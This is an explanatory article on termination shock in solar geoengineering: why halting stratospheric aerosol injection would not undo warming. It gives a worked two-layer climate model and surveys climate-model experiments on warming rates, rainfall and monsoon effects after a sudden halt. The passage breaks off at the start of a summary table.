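# Termination shock in solar geoengineering: why stopping is not undoing

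## Solar geoengineering, and three things that stopping it might mean

Solar geoengineering is the deliberate reflection of sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. Many scientists and governments call it solar radiation management or solar radiation modification (SRM). Stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) is by far the most studied kind. Aircraft would release fine particles, or a gas that forms them, some 20 km above the ground. The particles would spread into a thin haze and reflect a little sunlight back to space, cooling the planet for as long as the releases continued. In climate models, temperatures rise fast if a large programme stops suddenly while greenhouse gas levels are still high. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock.

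### How the cooling would work

The natural example is a volcano. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo, in the Philippines, threw about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the dry, stable layer of air that begins roughly 11 km up at the poles and 17 km at the equator. There the gas turned into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid, which winds carried around the globe. The average surface temperature fell by about 0.5 °C, and the cooling wore off within about three years.

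Rain washes sulphur out of the lower atmosphere in days or weeks, so ordinary air pollution has to be replaced constantly to affect the climate. The stratosphere has no rain, so the droplets stay there for one to two years before sinking out. An SAI programme would resemble a small, continuous Pinatubo eruption, with a fleet of aircraft replacing the droplets as they fell.

Sulphur is the usual candidate because sulphur from volcanoes is known to cool the planet, though chemists have also looked at calcite, alumina and silica. By one estimate, a kilogram of well-placed sulphur would offset the warming from several hundred thousand kilograms of carbon dioxide. A 2020 estimate put the cost at about $18 billion a year for each degree of warming avoided, which a large state could easily afford but a rich individual could not. Each additional kilogram has less effect, because droplets in a thicker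 haze merge and grow, and larger droplets reflect less light per kilogram and fall sooner.

Climate scientists compare the effects of a haze and a greenhouse gas using radiative forcing, a change in the balance between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the heat it radiates to space. When its temperature is steady, the Earth absorbs and radiates about 240 watts per square metre, averaged over its whole surface. A positive forcing warms the planet until it is hot enough to radiate the surplus away, and a negative forcing cools it. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of slightly less than +4 watts per square metre. A haze that reduced the absorbed sunlight by the same amount, less than 2% of the total, would cancel that forcing and leave the global average temperature about where it was.

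The warming and cooling cancel only on average, not in each place, because carbon dioxide traps outgoing heat day and night in every season, while a haze blocks sunlight only where and when the sun is shining. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, a compilation for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes that SAI could start to lower global temperature within months, but that changing the temperature also changes the water cycle, and that for some regions models differ even on whether rainfall would increase or decrease. A haze also wouldn't stop carbon dioxide from dissolving in seawater and making it more acidic.

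For stopping, though, the important mismatch is in how long the two forcings last. The aerosols last one to two years. The oceans and plants take up part of each year's carbon dioxide emissions fairly soon, but a large share stays in the air for hundreds of years and some for thousands. The negative forcing therefore has to be constantly renewed to offset a positive forcing that persists on its own. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?*, an explainer from a media site devoted to the subject, describes the technique as a mask for many of the effects of climate change. The masked warming is the gap between the actual temperature and the temperature that the same greenhouse gases would produce without SAI. As long as emissions continue, the masked warming grows, and the programme has to grow with it to hold the temperature steady.

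### Where things stood in late 2026

Nobody has deployed SAI on a scale that could affect the climate. Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, releases weather balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "Cooling Credits"; Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) likens the business to a cross between climate activism and a garage start-up, which seems fair. Stardust, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, is a more serious venture. Young (2026), in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, reported in September that it had raised $75 million to develop reflective particles of its own design and wanted governments as its customers. The company says it will not deploy the particles on its own initiative. It is hard to tell from outside whether governments are interested in buying. Hiar (2026), in *Behind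 closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting*, quotes two former government insiders who say that policymakers in the United States and the European Union are considering the technology but are not yet willing to admit it in public. This is second-hand testimony from two people, but it is consistent with recent investment in the field.

The closest governments have come to a ban is a 2010 decision by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity. They asked that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity take place without an adequate scientific basis, except for small, controlled research studies. Roguski (2026), in *Conference Of the Parties #17 of the Convention On Biological Diversity*, a campaigner's blog post, reproduces the wording. The United States is not a party to the convention. Governments have considered two resolutions on SRM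 at the UN Environment Assembly and, according to Lazard, adopted neither. In May 2026, the UN Environment Programme published a working paper that judged SRM not currently viable as a response to climate change but called further research under global coordination prudent. An international group of legal, social and natural scientists attacked that position in November. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), they oppose development, outdoor experiments and deployment, but not ordinary atmospheric research. Hundreds of researchers had earlier signed the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, which called for an end to public funding of research in the field. Others are moving the opposite way. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) counted more than 250 people at an October summit in Reykjavik, still deeply divided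 over money, governance and deployment. Also in October, the Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) offered policymakers four scenarios, set in 2036, for rehearsing decisions they might face.

### What counts as termination shock

Termination shock is the rapid warming that would follow if a large SAI programme stopped suddenly and nobody restarted it in time. SRM360 points out that if SAI were cooling the planet by only a few tenths of a degree, ending it abruptly would not lead to dramatic warming, because it would be masking little warming. The same is true of a programme abandoned in its first year or two. An interruption of a few months would not cause termination shock either, because the droplets already aloft would still be reflecting sunlight. But if a programme ran for decades while greenhouse gases rose and then suddenly ended for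 good, the temperature would rebound over about a decade. How likely this is to happen is disputed.

The terminology took some time to settle. Among the papers that SRM360 cites, a 2013 paper by Jones and colleagues has "termination effect" in its title, and a 2018 paper by Parker and Irvine has "termination shock". It is unclear who coined the second phrase. Astronomers also use it for the boundary far beyond the planets where the solar wind drops below the speed of sound. Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock* (2021), in which a Texan billionaire starts shooting sulphur into the stratosphere on his own authority, brought the phrase to a wider audience. The phrase is reasonably exact, since "termination" is the end of the programme and "shock" refers more to the speed of the warming than to its final size.

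### Halting, going back, and catching up

People who ask whether SAI could be stopped may have any of three things in mind, and it is easy to slide between them.

People who ask whether solar geoengineering can be stopped may be asking whether somebody could halt it, meaning end the injections regardless of what follows. For stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), this is about as easy as it could be for anything of that size, since the aircraft only have to stay on the ground.

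People who ask whether solar geoengineering can be stopped may mean only whether the injections can be halted. They may also want to know whether the world could return to its state just before the injections began, or whether it would end up on the no-deployment path, the course it would have taken had nobody ever started. Halting the injections guarantees neither of these outcomes for the climate and everything that depends on it.

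A simple timeline shows the difference. Suppose that SAI begins when the world is 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation, and holds the temperature at that level for 40 years. Emissions continue, and by the fortieth year the air contains enough greenhouse gas for 3 °C of warming. Then the injections stop and never resume. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose also that the underlying warming rises steadily over the 40 years and then levels off.

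| Moment | Actual warming | Warming from the same gases without SAI | Masked warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before SAI begins | 1.5 °C | 1.5 °C | none |
| Year 20 | 1.5 °C | 2.25 °C | 0.75 °C |
| Year 40, before the halt | 1.5 °C | 3 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Long after the halt | close to 3 °C | 3 °C | none |

The halt in this story succeeds completely. Nothing malfunctions, nobody defies the order, and the haze is gone two years later. The programme had held warming at 1.5 °C until the day it ended, and ending it causes the world to warm towards 3 °C.

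Stopping the injections would therefore not return the world to its earlier state. In year 40 the temperature is the same as it was at the start, but there is a haze in the stratosphere and far more carbon dioxide in the air below. Halting the injections would clear the haze but give up the old temperature, because it does nothing to remove the carbon dioxide. To have both the old temperature and a sky without the haze, people would have to bring greenhouse gases back down to roughly their starting levels. That would require carbon dioxide removal, which means taking the gas out of the air and storing it, on an enormous scale.

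The Pinatubo eruption is a slightly misleading guide to what happens when stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) stops. After the eruption, the droplets fell out, the cooling faded, and the climate returned to roughly its earlier state. It could do so because the episode lasted only about three years, during which greenhouse gases hardly rose. Advocates of SAI sometimes list reversibility among its merits, and the claim holds up well for the aerosols themselves, whose forcing disappears within a couple of years of the last flight. But after 40 years of SAI, most of the change would be in the greenhouse gases whose warming the aerosols had masked, and stopping the flights would not remove those gases.

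The halted world seems to catch up with the no-deployment path in global temperature, since both end near 3 °C. But a world that had never used SAI would have warmed to that level over four decades, giving farmers, city planners and wild species time to adjust a little each year. The halted world would reach the same temperature without that gradual adjustment.

The table's third column gives the warming from the gases actually in the air, which is the right comparison for working out the masked warming. It matches the no-deployment path only if people would have emitted just as much without SAI, and they might not have. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, the lawyer who led the November critique, told the University of Amsterdam that solar geoengineering "would make the emissions behind the overshoot easier to continue" (the overshoot being the stretch of warming beyond 1.5 °C). If she is right,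 a world without SAI might have stopped at, say, 2.5 °C, and halting SAI would lead to a hotter climate than either the one people started with or the one they would otherwise have had. Some supporters of SAI expect the reverse, that it would give people time to build up carbon removal, in which case the no-deployment path would have been the hotter one. To estimate that path, a modeller has to guess what governments would have done about emissions without SAI.

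## Why temperature rises quickly when the aerosols are gone

Almost nothing changes on the day after the last flight. *Rapid and extensive warming following cessation of solar radiation management* (McCusker, Armour and colleagues, 2014) puts the return to natural aerosol levels at one to two years. By then the full greenhouse forcing is acting on the surface. The land and upper ocean warm within years, while the deep ocean warms over centuries.

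Ordinary climate change is slower because its forcing builds up gradually. If carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, it takes about 70 years to double, so the forcing grows by roughly 0.05 watts per square metre (W/m²) each year. Halting a programme that masks 3 W/m² adds more than fifty years of that growth in two or three years.

### A model with two layers

Climate scientists have a model of this that fits on two lines. It treats the Earth as two slabs, a surface layer (the air, the land and the top of the ocean) and the deep ocean beneath it:

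$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = F - \lambda T - \gamma\,(T - D)$$

$$K\,\frac{dD}{dt} = \gamma\,(T - D)$$

T is the temperature change of the surface layer, D is the temperature change of the deep ocean, t is time in years and F is the radiative forcing. The left side of each equation is the rate at which that layer gains heat. In the top equation, F adds heat, λT is the extra heat that a warmer surface radiates to space, and γ(T − D) is the heat that passes down into the deep ocean. The bottom equation has only that last term because the deep ocean exchanges heat only with the surface layer.

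The four constants come from *Transient Climate Response in a Two-Layer Energy-Balance Model* (Geoffroy, Saint-Martin and colleagues, 2013), which fits the two equations to 16 full climate models. An earlier version, *Transient climate response in a two-box energy-balance model* (2012), covered 12 models, and the spread in its results gives an idea of how much the models disagree.

| Symbol | Meaning | Average of 16 models | Range in the earlier 12 |
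|---|---|---|---|
| C | Heat capacity of the surface layer, W yr/m² per °C | 7.3 | 6.0 to 8.6 |
| K | Heat capacity of the deep ocean, W yr/m² per °C | 106 | 53 to 317 |
| λ | Extra heat radiated to space, W/m² per °C of surface warming | 1.13 | 0.61 to 1.58 |
| γ | Heat passed downward, W/m² per °C of difference between layers | 0.73 | 0.50 to 0.90 |

The heat capacities mean that, if no heat escaped, 1 W/m² would take 7.3 years to warm the surface layer by 1 °C and 106 years to warm the deep ocean by the same amount. Geoffroy and colleagues equate the surface layer to about 80 metres of ocean water and the deep layer to about 1,100 metres.

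These numbers are unusually suitable for studying termination shock because they come from simulations of an abrupt jump in forcing. Modelling groups had quadrupled carbon dioxide overnight in their models and run the simulations for about 150 years. Geoffroy and colleagues estimated λ from how the Earth's energy imbalance shrank as the simulated planet warmed. They estimated the slow part of the response from years 30 to 150 and the fast part from the first ten years. The fitted equations also reproduced the temperatures well in a different experiment, in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, though they ran slightly too warm for a few models. A sudden halt to SAI would also cause an abrupt jump in forcing, but a smaller one than the 6.8 W/m² that the quadrupling produced on average.

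One Russian model, INM-CM4, accounts for most of the very wide range in K, with a value of 317. *Recent global temperature surge amplified by record-low planetary albedo* (2024) uses the averages without it, which lowers K to 91 and leaves the other constants almost unchanged. This change affects the warming centuries after a halt but has almost no effect on the first decade. Models of this type are still in everyday use, and Tsutsui (2025) credits them with a pivotal role in the latest climate assessment.

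### Stopping a programme that masks 3 W/m²

Suppose that SAI has been masking 3 W/m², about three-quarters of the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and that the injections stop for good. Let T and D now stand for added warming, the difference between a world where the injections stop and one where they continue. Because the equations are linear, they also hold for these differences. The added warming therefore doesn't depend on how warm the world already was or on later emissions, provided that those are the same in both worlds.

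The aerosol decays with an e-folding time of one year, meaning that each year leaves about 37% of what was there at the start of it. The forcing that the halt has unmasked after t years is then

$$F(t) = 3\,(1 - e^{-t})$$

The deep ocean warms so little in the first decade that holding D at zero is a good approximation. The top equation becomes

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = 3\,(1 - e^{-t}) - (\lambda + \gamma)\,T$$

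Two numbers now describe the surface layer. Its response time is C/(λ + γ) = 7.3/1.86, or 3.92 years. The temperature at which it would level off is 3/(λ + γ) = 3/1.86, or 1.61 °C. Solving the equation from a start at T = 0 gives

$$T(t) = 1.61\,\left[\,1 - 1.34\,e^{-t/3.92} + 0.34\,e^{-t}\,\right]$$

where 1.34 is 3.92/(3.92 − 1) and 0.34 is 1/(3.92 − 1). After five years, the first exponential is 0.280 and the second is 0.007. The bracket comes to 1 − 0.375 + 0.002 = 0.627, and 0.627 × 1.61 = 1.01 °C. The other entries in the third column below follow in the same way. The fourth column solves both equations together and lets the deep ocean warm.

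| Years after the halt | Forcing still masked, W/m² | Added warming, deep ocean fixed | Added warming, deep ocean free to warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.14 °C | 0.14 °C |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.39 °C | 0.39 °C |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.01 °C | 1.01 °C |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.44 °C | 1.46 °C |
| 20 | 0.00 | 1.60 °C | 1.65 °C |
| 100 | 0.00 | 1.61 °C | 1.94 °C |
| Eventually | 0.00 | 1.61 °C | 2.65 °C |

The planet would warm slowly in the first year because much of the haze would remain and the ocean would have had little time to respond to the extra sunlight. After three months the added warming is only about 0.01 °C, which is why SRM360's *Termination shock* can show that restarting within a few months avoids the rapid warming. Warming then speeds up, peaking at about 0.26 °C a year shortly before the end of the second year. That is about thirteen times the observed rate since 1975, which McCusker and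 colleagues cite as 0.2 °C per decade.

### The fast ocean and the slow ocean

The approximation cannot account for a gap in the table. Warming stops at 1.61 °C if the deep ocean's temperature is held fixed, but continues slowly to 2.65 °C, which is 3/λ, if that temperature can change.

Ten years after the halt, the full 3 W/m² is acting on the surface layer. The warmer surface radiates about 55% of it back to space, another 34% flows into the deep ocean, and only the remaining 11% still heats the surface layer. The deep ocean takes up heat so effectively at this point because it has warmed by only about 0.06 °C. As its temperature D rises, the difference T − D shrinks, less heat flows downward, and the surface has to warm further until it radiates all 3 W/m² to space. Once the layers have warmed equally, no heat flows downward, so the final temperature depends on λ alone.

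The exact solution therefore contains two exponentials. The fast response has a time constant of 3.9 years and accounts for 59% of the eventual warming, or 1.58 °C here. The slow response has a time constant of about 240 years and accounts for the other 41%. About half of the eventual 2.65 °C arrives within eight years of the halt, but reaching 95% takes about 500 years.

Full climate models behave similarly. Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, found that in 11 of them, temperature approached the path it would have followed without geoengineering with an average e-folding time of 6.3 years. They compare this with the average fast response time of 4.1 years across the 16 models of Geoffroy and colleagues. (That is the mean of the models' own response times; computing one from their averaged constants gives 3.9 years.) The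 6.3-year figure is roughly what one would expect from the two equations, because a single exponential fitted to the whole temperature gap also captures some of the slow response.

After SAI halts, the surface nearly catches up with the no-deployment temperature but stays a little below it for a long time. While SAI keeps the surface cool, less heat enters the deep ocean. The deep ocean is therefore colder at the halt than it would have been without SAI, and it goes on drawing heat down from the surface. Jones and colleagues found this shortfall in most of their models 20 years after the halt, usually a few tenths of a degree or less.

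The slow response would also delay some of the cooling if people quickly removed large amounts of carbon dioxide. The surface would cool within years, but a good part of the warming would linger because the deep ocean would release stored heat. Geoffroy and colleagues, following Held and others, call this part the "recalcitrant component" of global warming.

### What sets the size and what sets the speed

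To show which constants matter, each row below repeats the 3 W/m² example with one of them changed. The first three columns of results are calculated with the deep ocean held fixed, and the last gives the eventual warming.

| Case | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.14 °C | 1.01 °C | 1.44 °C | 2.65 °C |
| Half the forcing masked (1.5 W/m²) | 0.07 °C | 0.51 °C | 0.72 °C | 1.33 °C |
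| Aerosol vanishes at once | 0.36 °C | 1.16 °C | 1.49 °C | 2.65 °C |
| Aerosol e-folding time of 2 years | 0.08 °C | 0.83 °C | 1.37 °C | 2.65 °C |
| Surface heat capacity doubled | 0.07 °C | 0.64 °C | 1.10 °C | 2.65 °C |
| λ = 0.61 (a very sensitive climate) | 0.14 °C | 1.15 °C | 1.80 °C | 4.92 °C |
| λ = 1.58 (an insensitive climate) | 0.14 °C | 0.91 °C | 1.22 °C | 1.90 °C |

The added warming is proportional to the masked forcing, so halving the forcing halves every number in its row. The other constants determine how much of that warming arrives by a given year. The aerosol lifetime matters a great deal in the first year but much less after ten, because by then the haze is gone in every case. The heat capacity of the ocean's surface layer matters for longer. Doubling it would make the added warming after a decade about a quarter smaller.

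The fast warming takes years rather than centuries, and its duration depends on how long the aerosols last and how quickly the surface layer responds. The rate in degrees per decade also depends on the masked forcing, because a larger forcing produces more warming in the same time. McCusker and colleagues call the jump in forcing the principal control on this rate.

Climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, has little effect on warming at first. The two values of λ in the table are the extremes among the 12 models. They give eventual warming of 1.9 °C and 4.9 °C, but the same first-year warming to two decimal places. This is because λ enters the equation only through λT, the extra heat radiated to space, which is small while T is small, whatever the value of λ. McCusker and colleagues found the same thing in a somewhat more detailed ocean model, where sensitivity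 barely affected the initial rate of warming but became important over 20 years. Uncertainty about climate sensitivity is therefore a poor reason to doubt that abruptly halting a large programme would cause fast warming.

The masked forcing depends on how long a programme has run and on what happened to emissions in the meantime. In the same ocean model, McCusker and colleagues used SAI to hold forcing at its 2000 level, then stopped it abruptly. With high emissions, stopping after 20 years released about 1 W/m² of masked forcing. This caused a brief spike, after which warming continued at about the pace it would have had anyway. Stopping after 80 years released more than 5 W/m², and the planet warmed by 0.6 to 2 °C per decade over the next two decades, depending on climate sensitivity. With strong emission cuts, the release stayed below about 2 W/m² no matter when SAI stopped, and the 20-year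 warming rate stayed below about 0.4 °C per decade.

Stopping a small programme causes no termination shock, for the same reason. If SAI masks 0.3 W/m², a tenth of the amount in the example, a permanent halt adds 0.10 °C after five years and 0.14 °C after ten. That is about as large as ordinary year-to-year swings in global temperature, such as those caused by El Niño. A programme that is safe to abandon at first can therefore become dangerous to stop as it grows along with the greenhouse gases, even if the technology doesn't change.

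Harm need not grow in proportion to temperature. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model of SAI and asset prices, assumes that a halt does no damage when there is no masked warming, and that damage at first rises more than proportionally as masked warming builds up. If so, ending a young programme would do even less harm than the temperatures suggest. The physics neither supports nor contradicts this assumption about economies, but it seems reasonable if people can absorb small changes and struggle with large ones.

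### What two layers leave out

The model has one surface temperature for the whole planet. Land has far less heat capacity than ocean and warms faster, and the high latitudes warm faster than the tropics, so most people would experience faster warming than the global average. The model also leaves out rainfall and weather. Weather would add natural ups and downs to the smooth temperature curve and might make the first year or two of a shock hard to recognise.

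Treating the ocean as two slabs is also a simplification. *Analytical insights into the transient climate response* (2026) models it as a continuous column through which heat diffuses, so the effective heat capacity changes with time. In this model, full adjustment takes thousands of years. The 240-year time constant is best read as a summary of simulations that ran for only 150 years, too short for heat to reach much of the deep ocean.

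The model also simplifies by holding λ constant. Heat enters the deep ocean mainly in particular regions, and this can alter how much heat the whole planet radiates to space. To allow for this, Geoffroy (2012) multiplies the γ(T − D) term in the surface equation by an extra factor, ε, in a later version of the model. If ε is above 1, the surface levels off at a lower temperature in the first decades and has more warming left for later centuries.

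The example also treats a watt of lost sunlight as equal to a watt of greenhouse forcing. Jones and colleagues cite an average from four climate models in which a change in sunlight changed the temperature only 78% as much as the same forcing from carbon dioxide. If that ratio held for aerosols, a haze reflecting 3 W/m² would mask only the warming from about 2.3 W/m² of carbon dioxide forcing, and the added warming ten years after a halt would be 1.1 °C instead of 1.4 °C. The ratio for sulphate could be different, though, because those models imitated SAI by dimming the sun, while a real haze also absorbs some heat and warms the stratosphere.

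## What climate models and real losses of aerosol show

The two-layer model has no continents, seasons or rain. Since the mid-2000s, climate scientists have run the same experiment in fuller models. They cool a simulated Earth for some decades while carbon dioxide rises, then stop the cooling and keep the model running. The planet warms quickly after a large programme ends in every experiment described here, but the published rates range from about 0.4 to about 9 °C per decade. Most of that spread comes from how much warming the experimenters chose to mask before the halt and how many years they averaged over after it.

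### The first estimates

Matthews and Caldeira (2008), in *Transient climate-carbon simulations of planetary geoengineering*, summarised an experiment they had published in full the year before. They used a simplified global model that included ocean circulation, sea ice, vegetation and the carbon cycle. They assumed business-as-usual emissions, with no special effort to cut carbon dioxide, and simulated geoengineering by dimming the sun. When they restored full sunlight, the planet warmed at up to 20 times the rate at the time of the study, which was about 0.2 °C per decade. ClimateSight's blog post *Modelling Geoengineering* gives the same result as up to 4 °C per decade. The warming was faster and lasted longer when the modelled climate was more sensitive.

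The figure of up to 4 °C per decade is a peak rate, so it doesn't mean that the planet warms by 4 °C in a decade. In the worked example with 3 W/m² of masked forcing, the surface warms by 0.26 °C a year at its fastest, or 2.6 °C per decade, but it warms by only 1.46 °C in the first ten years.

In *Climate engineering and the risk of rapid climate change*, Ross and Matthews (2009) examined how much the effect of stopping geoengineering depends on climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, which is not known precisely. They used MAGICC, a fast model of the global average climate. The United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has relied on it for temperature projections. They chose a mid-range scenario in which emissions grow quickly until 2050 and then decline. From 2020 to 2059, an artificial negative forcing cancelled all of the human forcing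 and brought the temperature back to about its 1990 level. They removed this artificial forcing all at once in 2060. They ran the model about 40 times with geoengineering and 40 times without, varying the sensitivity from 0.5 to 10 °C, and weighted the results by how likely each sensitivity was.

The most likely warming in the first decade after the halt was 1.3 °C, with a 90% range of 1.0 to 1.7 °C. In the second decade it was 0.33 °C, slightly more than the 0.29 °C in the fastest-warming decade without geoengineering, so most of the shock was over within ten years. Warming in the first decade varied by a factor of only 1.7, although the estimate of climate sensitivity that Ross and Matthews adopted had a likely range of 1.5 to 6.2 °C, a factor of four.

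Their results also show how misleading a single year can be. The fastest year of warming ranged from 0.13 °C in the least sensitive climate to 0.76 °C in the most sensitive. The upper figure would amount to 7.6 °C per decade if it continued, but by the end of the decade warming had slowed to less than 0.1 °C a year.

Brovkin, Petoukhov and colleagues (2009), in *Geoengineering climate by stratospheric sulfur injections*, modelled a scenario in which people burn 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, nine-tenths of it between 2000 and 2300. People had emitted about 300 billion tonnes by 2000. Carbon dioxide peaks at 1,900 parts per million, nearly seven times its pre-industrial level, and without SAI the planet would warm by about 7 °C. Sulphate aerosols hold the warming at 2 °C until 2300, when the injections stop.

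The abstract gives the warming as up to 5 °C within several decades, while the results section gives 4 °C within a few decades. The two figures are compatible because SAI was masking about 5 °C in total and the last part of that warming arrives slowly. Thirty years after the halt, Arctic winters in the model were 6 to 10 °C warmer and summers on the northern continents were about 6 °C warmer. These regional figures are rough because each cell of the model's atmosphere spans 51 degrees of longitude.

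If "a few decades" means three, the average rate was about 1.3 °C per decade. That is no faster than the first decade in Ross and Matthews, but it lasted three times as long. Brovkin and colleagues compared this warming with the Paleocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, one of the most abrupt warmings in the geological record. During that event, about 55 million years ago, the sea surface warmed by 5 to 8 °C over a few thousand years.

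### Eleven models and the same halt

These three experiments differ in emissions, start date, length and model, so it is hard to tell why their results differ. Modelling groups set up the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP) to remove this problem by running identical experiments. Jones and colleagues analysed one called G2, which 11 groups had run.

Each model started from the pre-industrial climate, and carbon dioxide then rose by 1% a year. The modellers dimmed the sun a little more each year to offset the rise. They knew how much dimming would balance a quadrupling of carbon dioxide in their own model. Quadrupling takes about 140 years at that rate, and the forcing grows almost linearly over that time, so they applied about 1/140 of the full dimming in the first year, 2/140 in the second, and so on. After 50 years they abruptly restored the sun to full strength and ran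 the model for another 20 years. A comparison run had the same rise in carbon dioxide but no dimming.

By year 50, carbon dioxide had risen 64% to roughly 460 parts per million, a little above today's level of about 430. The comparison runs had warmed by 1.33 °C on average and the dimmed runs by 0.12 °C, so the dimming was masking about 1.2 °C of warming.

Jones and colleagues measured what happened next in two ways. One is the termination acceleration factor:

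$$\alpha = \frac{\text{warming rate in the ten years after the halt}}{\text{average warming rate over the 70-year comparison run}}$$

The factor averaged 4.1 across the models. The comparison runs warmed by about 0.3 °C per decade, so this means roughly 1.2 °C of warming in the first decade. (The match with the 4.1-year response time from Geoffroy and colleagues is a coincidence.)

The other measure, the e-folding time of the temperature gap between the two runs, averaged 6.3 years. At that rate, a gap of 1.2 °C would shrink to about 0.44 °C after 6.3 years and about 0.25 °C after ten.

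The acceleration factor can be calculated from the e-folding time and the size of the gap. With an e-folding time of 6.3 years, 80% of the gap, or 0.96 °C, closes in the first decade. The comparison run warms by 0.3 °C over the same decade, so the total is 1.26 °C, or 4.2 times the usual rate. If the modellers had waited 100 years before restoring full sunlight, the gap would have been about twice as large and the acceleration factor around eight, but the e-folding time would have been much the same. The figure of 4.1 is therefore specific to this experiment, as Jones and colleagues warned, and should not be applied to a real programme. The e-folding time is a better guide because it depends mostly on how the ocean takes up heat.

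The acceleration factor ranged from 2.4 in a Chinese model, BNU-ESM, to 7.0 in an American one, GISS-E2-R. The factor was low in BNU-ESM because dimming the sun had worked least well there. That model had already warmed the most by the time of the halt, so less delayed warming remained.

The models produced similar patterns of warming. Land warmed faster than ocean, and the northern hemisphere faster than the southern. The Arctic warmed fastest, at about 2.4 °C per decade, against 0.7 °C in the comparison runs. But the acceleration was greatest over the oceans and at low latitudes, where temperatures normally change slowly. A tropical forest might therefore warm less than the Arctic but depart further from its usual conditions. Only five groups supplied usable sea-ice data. In all five models, Arctic ice shrank faster after the halt, on average 4.3 times as fast as in the comparison run.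 Around Antarctica, four showed faster losses and one showed little change.

G2 is an imperfect test of SAI because its simulated sun brightened at once, whereas a haze would take a year or two to clear. To see how much this matters, Jones and colleagues compared G2 with G4, a GeoMIP experiment that simulates stratospheric aerosols. In the British model HadGEM2-ES, the e-folding time was 6.4 years after the dimming ended and 8.3 years after the aerosol injections ended. The delay slows the warming in the first few years but changes little else.

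### Stopping SAI in 2060

McCusker and colleagues simulated sulphate aerosol injection in CCSM4, a full climate model, under a very high emissions scenario. The simulated programme began in 2035, with the world about 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Over three years they raised the amount of sulphur in the stratosphere to 8 million tonnes, which cooled the planet by about 1 °C, back to its late twentieth-century temperature. They then increased it by 0.67 million tonnes a year to offset rising greenhouse gases. By 2060 the stratosphere contained about 23 million tonnes of sulphur, more than twice what Pinatubo put there, and they then set the amount to zero.

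In the simulation, the planet warmed by 1.16 °C per decade over the 20 years after SAI stopped, and by nearly 4 °C in 30 years. The same emissions without SAI produced less than 2 °C of warming over those 30 years. Land warmed faster still in the first five years, at an average of 3.3 °C per decade in summer, and 15 °C per decade in some places.

Temperature over land normally varies a lot from one five-year period to the next, so McCusker and colleagues divided each trend by the typical variation in trends of the same length during a simulated twentieth century. Averaged over land, the five-year summer trend was 1.3 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. The 20-year trend was much smaller in degrees per decade but came to 4.5 standard deviations, because natural swings largely cancel over 20 years and this warming continued. It exceeded six standard deviations in parts of the tropics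 with insecure food supplies. Sustained warming over most of the world's land at once would also make it harder for a good harvest in one region to make up for a bad one elsewhere.

In their simpler ocean model, McCusker and colleagues found that greenhouse gas levels affected the 20-year warming rate after a halt more than climate sensitivity did. With very high emissions and a halt in 2080, even the least sensitive climate they considered plausible warmed about twice as fast over 20 years as in the fastest-warming 20-year period of the simulated twentieth century. It also warmed faster than the most sensitive climate did with strong emission cuts.

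McCusker and colleagues conclude that SAI would be most useful in a world with high emissions or a very sensitive climate, but that the warming after a halt would also be worst there.

### Rain, plants and the monsoon

Global rainfall rises quickly after a halt, because a warmer surface evaporates more water. In the 11 models of Jones and colleagues, it increased 6.9 times as fast as in the comparison runs, though the factor ranged from 4 to 15. The regional pattern is much less certain. In most models, rainfall increased in the middle and high latitudes, and there were signs of drying around the Mediterranean, the Caribbean and the north of South America. Over large parts of the tropics, rainfall increased in some models and decreased in others.

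In simulations by McCusker and colleagues, 46% of the land that warmed over the 20 years after the halt also became drier, even though the world as a whole became wetter. They advise against relying on the regional pattern of rainfall changes. In India, for example, rainfall fell sharply in the first five years, but the monsoon strengthened over the full 20 years.

The Indian summer monsoon supplies nearly 80% of the year's rain to a region of more than a billion people. Bhowmick, Mishra and colleagues (2021), in *Response of the Indian summer monsoon to global warming*, examined it in seven of the G2 models. During the 50 years of dimming, temperatures in the region stayed close to pre-industrial levels and most of India became slightly drier, though the drying was not statistically significant. Moist air from the Arabian Sea dropped more of its rain on the Western Ghats, the mountains along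 India's west coast, and less of the moisture reached the interior.

After the halt, rainfall rose rapidly over most of the monsoon region, with significant increases in Bangladesh and parts of the Gangetic plain and southern India. The rain cooled the land somewhat, so India warmed by 0.5 to 1 °C less than the drier land to its north. The global average temperature in the seven models rose by about 1.5 °C in the first decade and 0.5 °C in the second. These figures cover only June to August and only seven of the 11 models, so they need not match the annual figure of roughly 1.2 °C for all 11.

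More rain may not help farmers who have spent 50 years adjusting to a drier monsoon, and a rapid increase could cause floods. The result is also uncertain, because when Bhowmick and colleagues averaged rainfall over the whole region, year-to-year variation was so large that they could hardly distinguish the rate of change during the dimming from the rate after it.

The models disagree most about plant growth, measured as the carbon that land plants take in and keep. Ten of the 11 G2 models simulated it. After the halt, plant growth slowed significantly in four, sped up significantly in one and did not change significantly in the other five. Some of the disagreement arises because only three of the models include nitrogen. In those three, plant growth tended to speed up, because microbes in the warmer soil break down dead matter faster and release nitrogen that feeds the plants. Only one of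 the three showed a significant increase, so it would be unwise to rely on this effect.

### Why the largest numbers come from extreme scenarios

The headline figures look much less contradictory once the table gives the period to which each applies.

| Experiment | Emissions and masking | Period after the halt | Warming |
|---|---|---|---|
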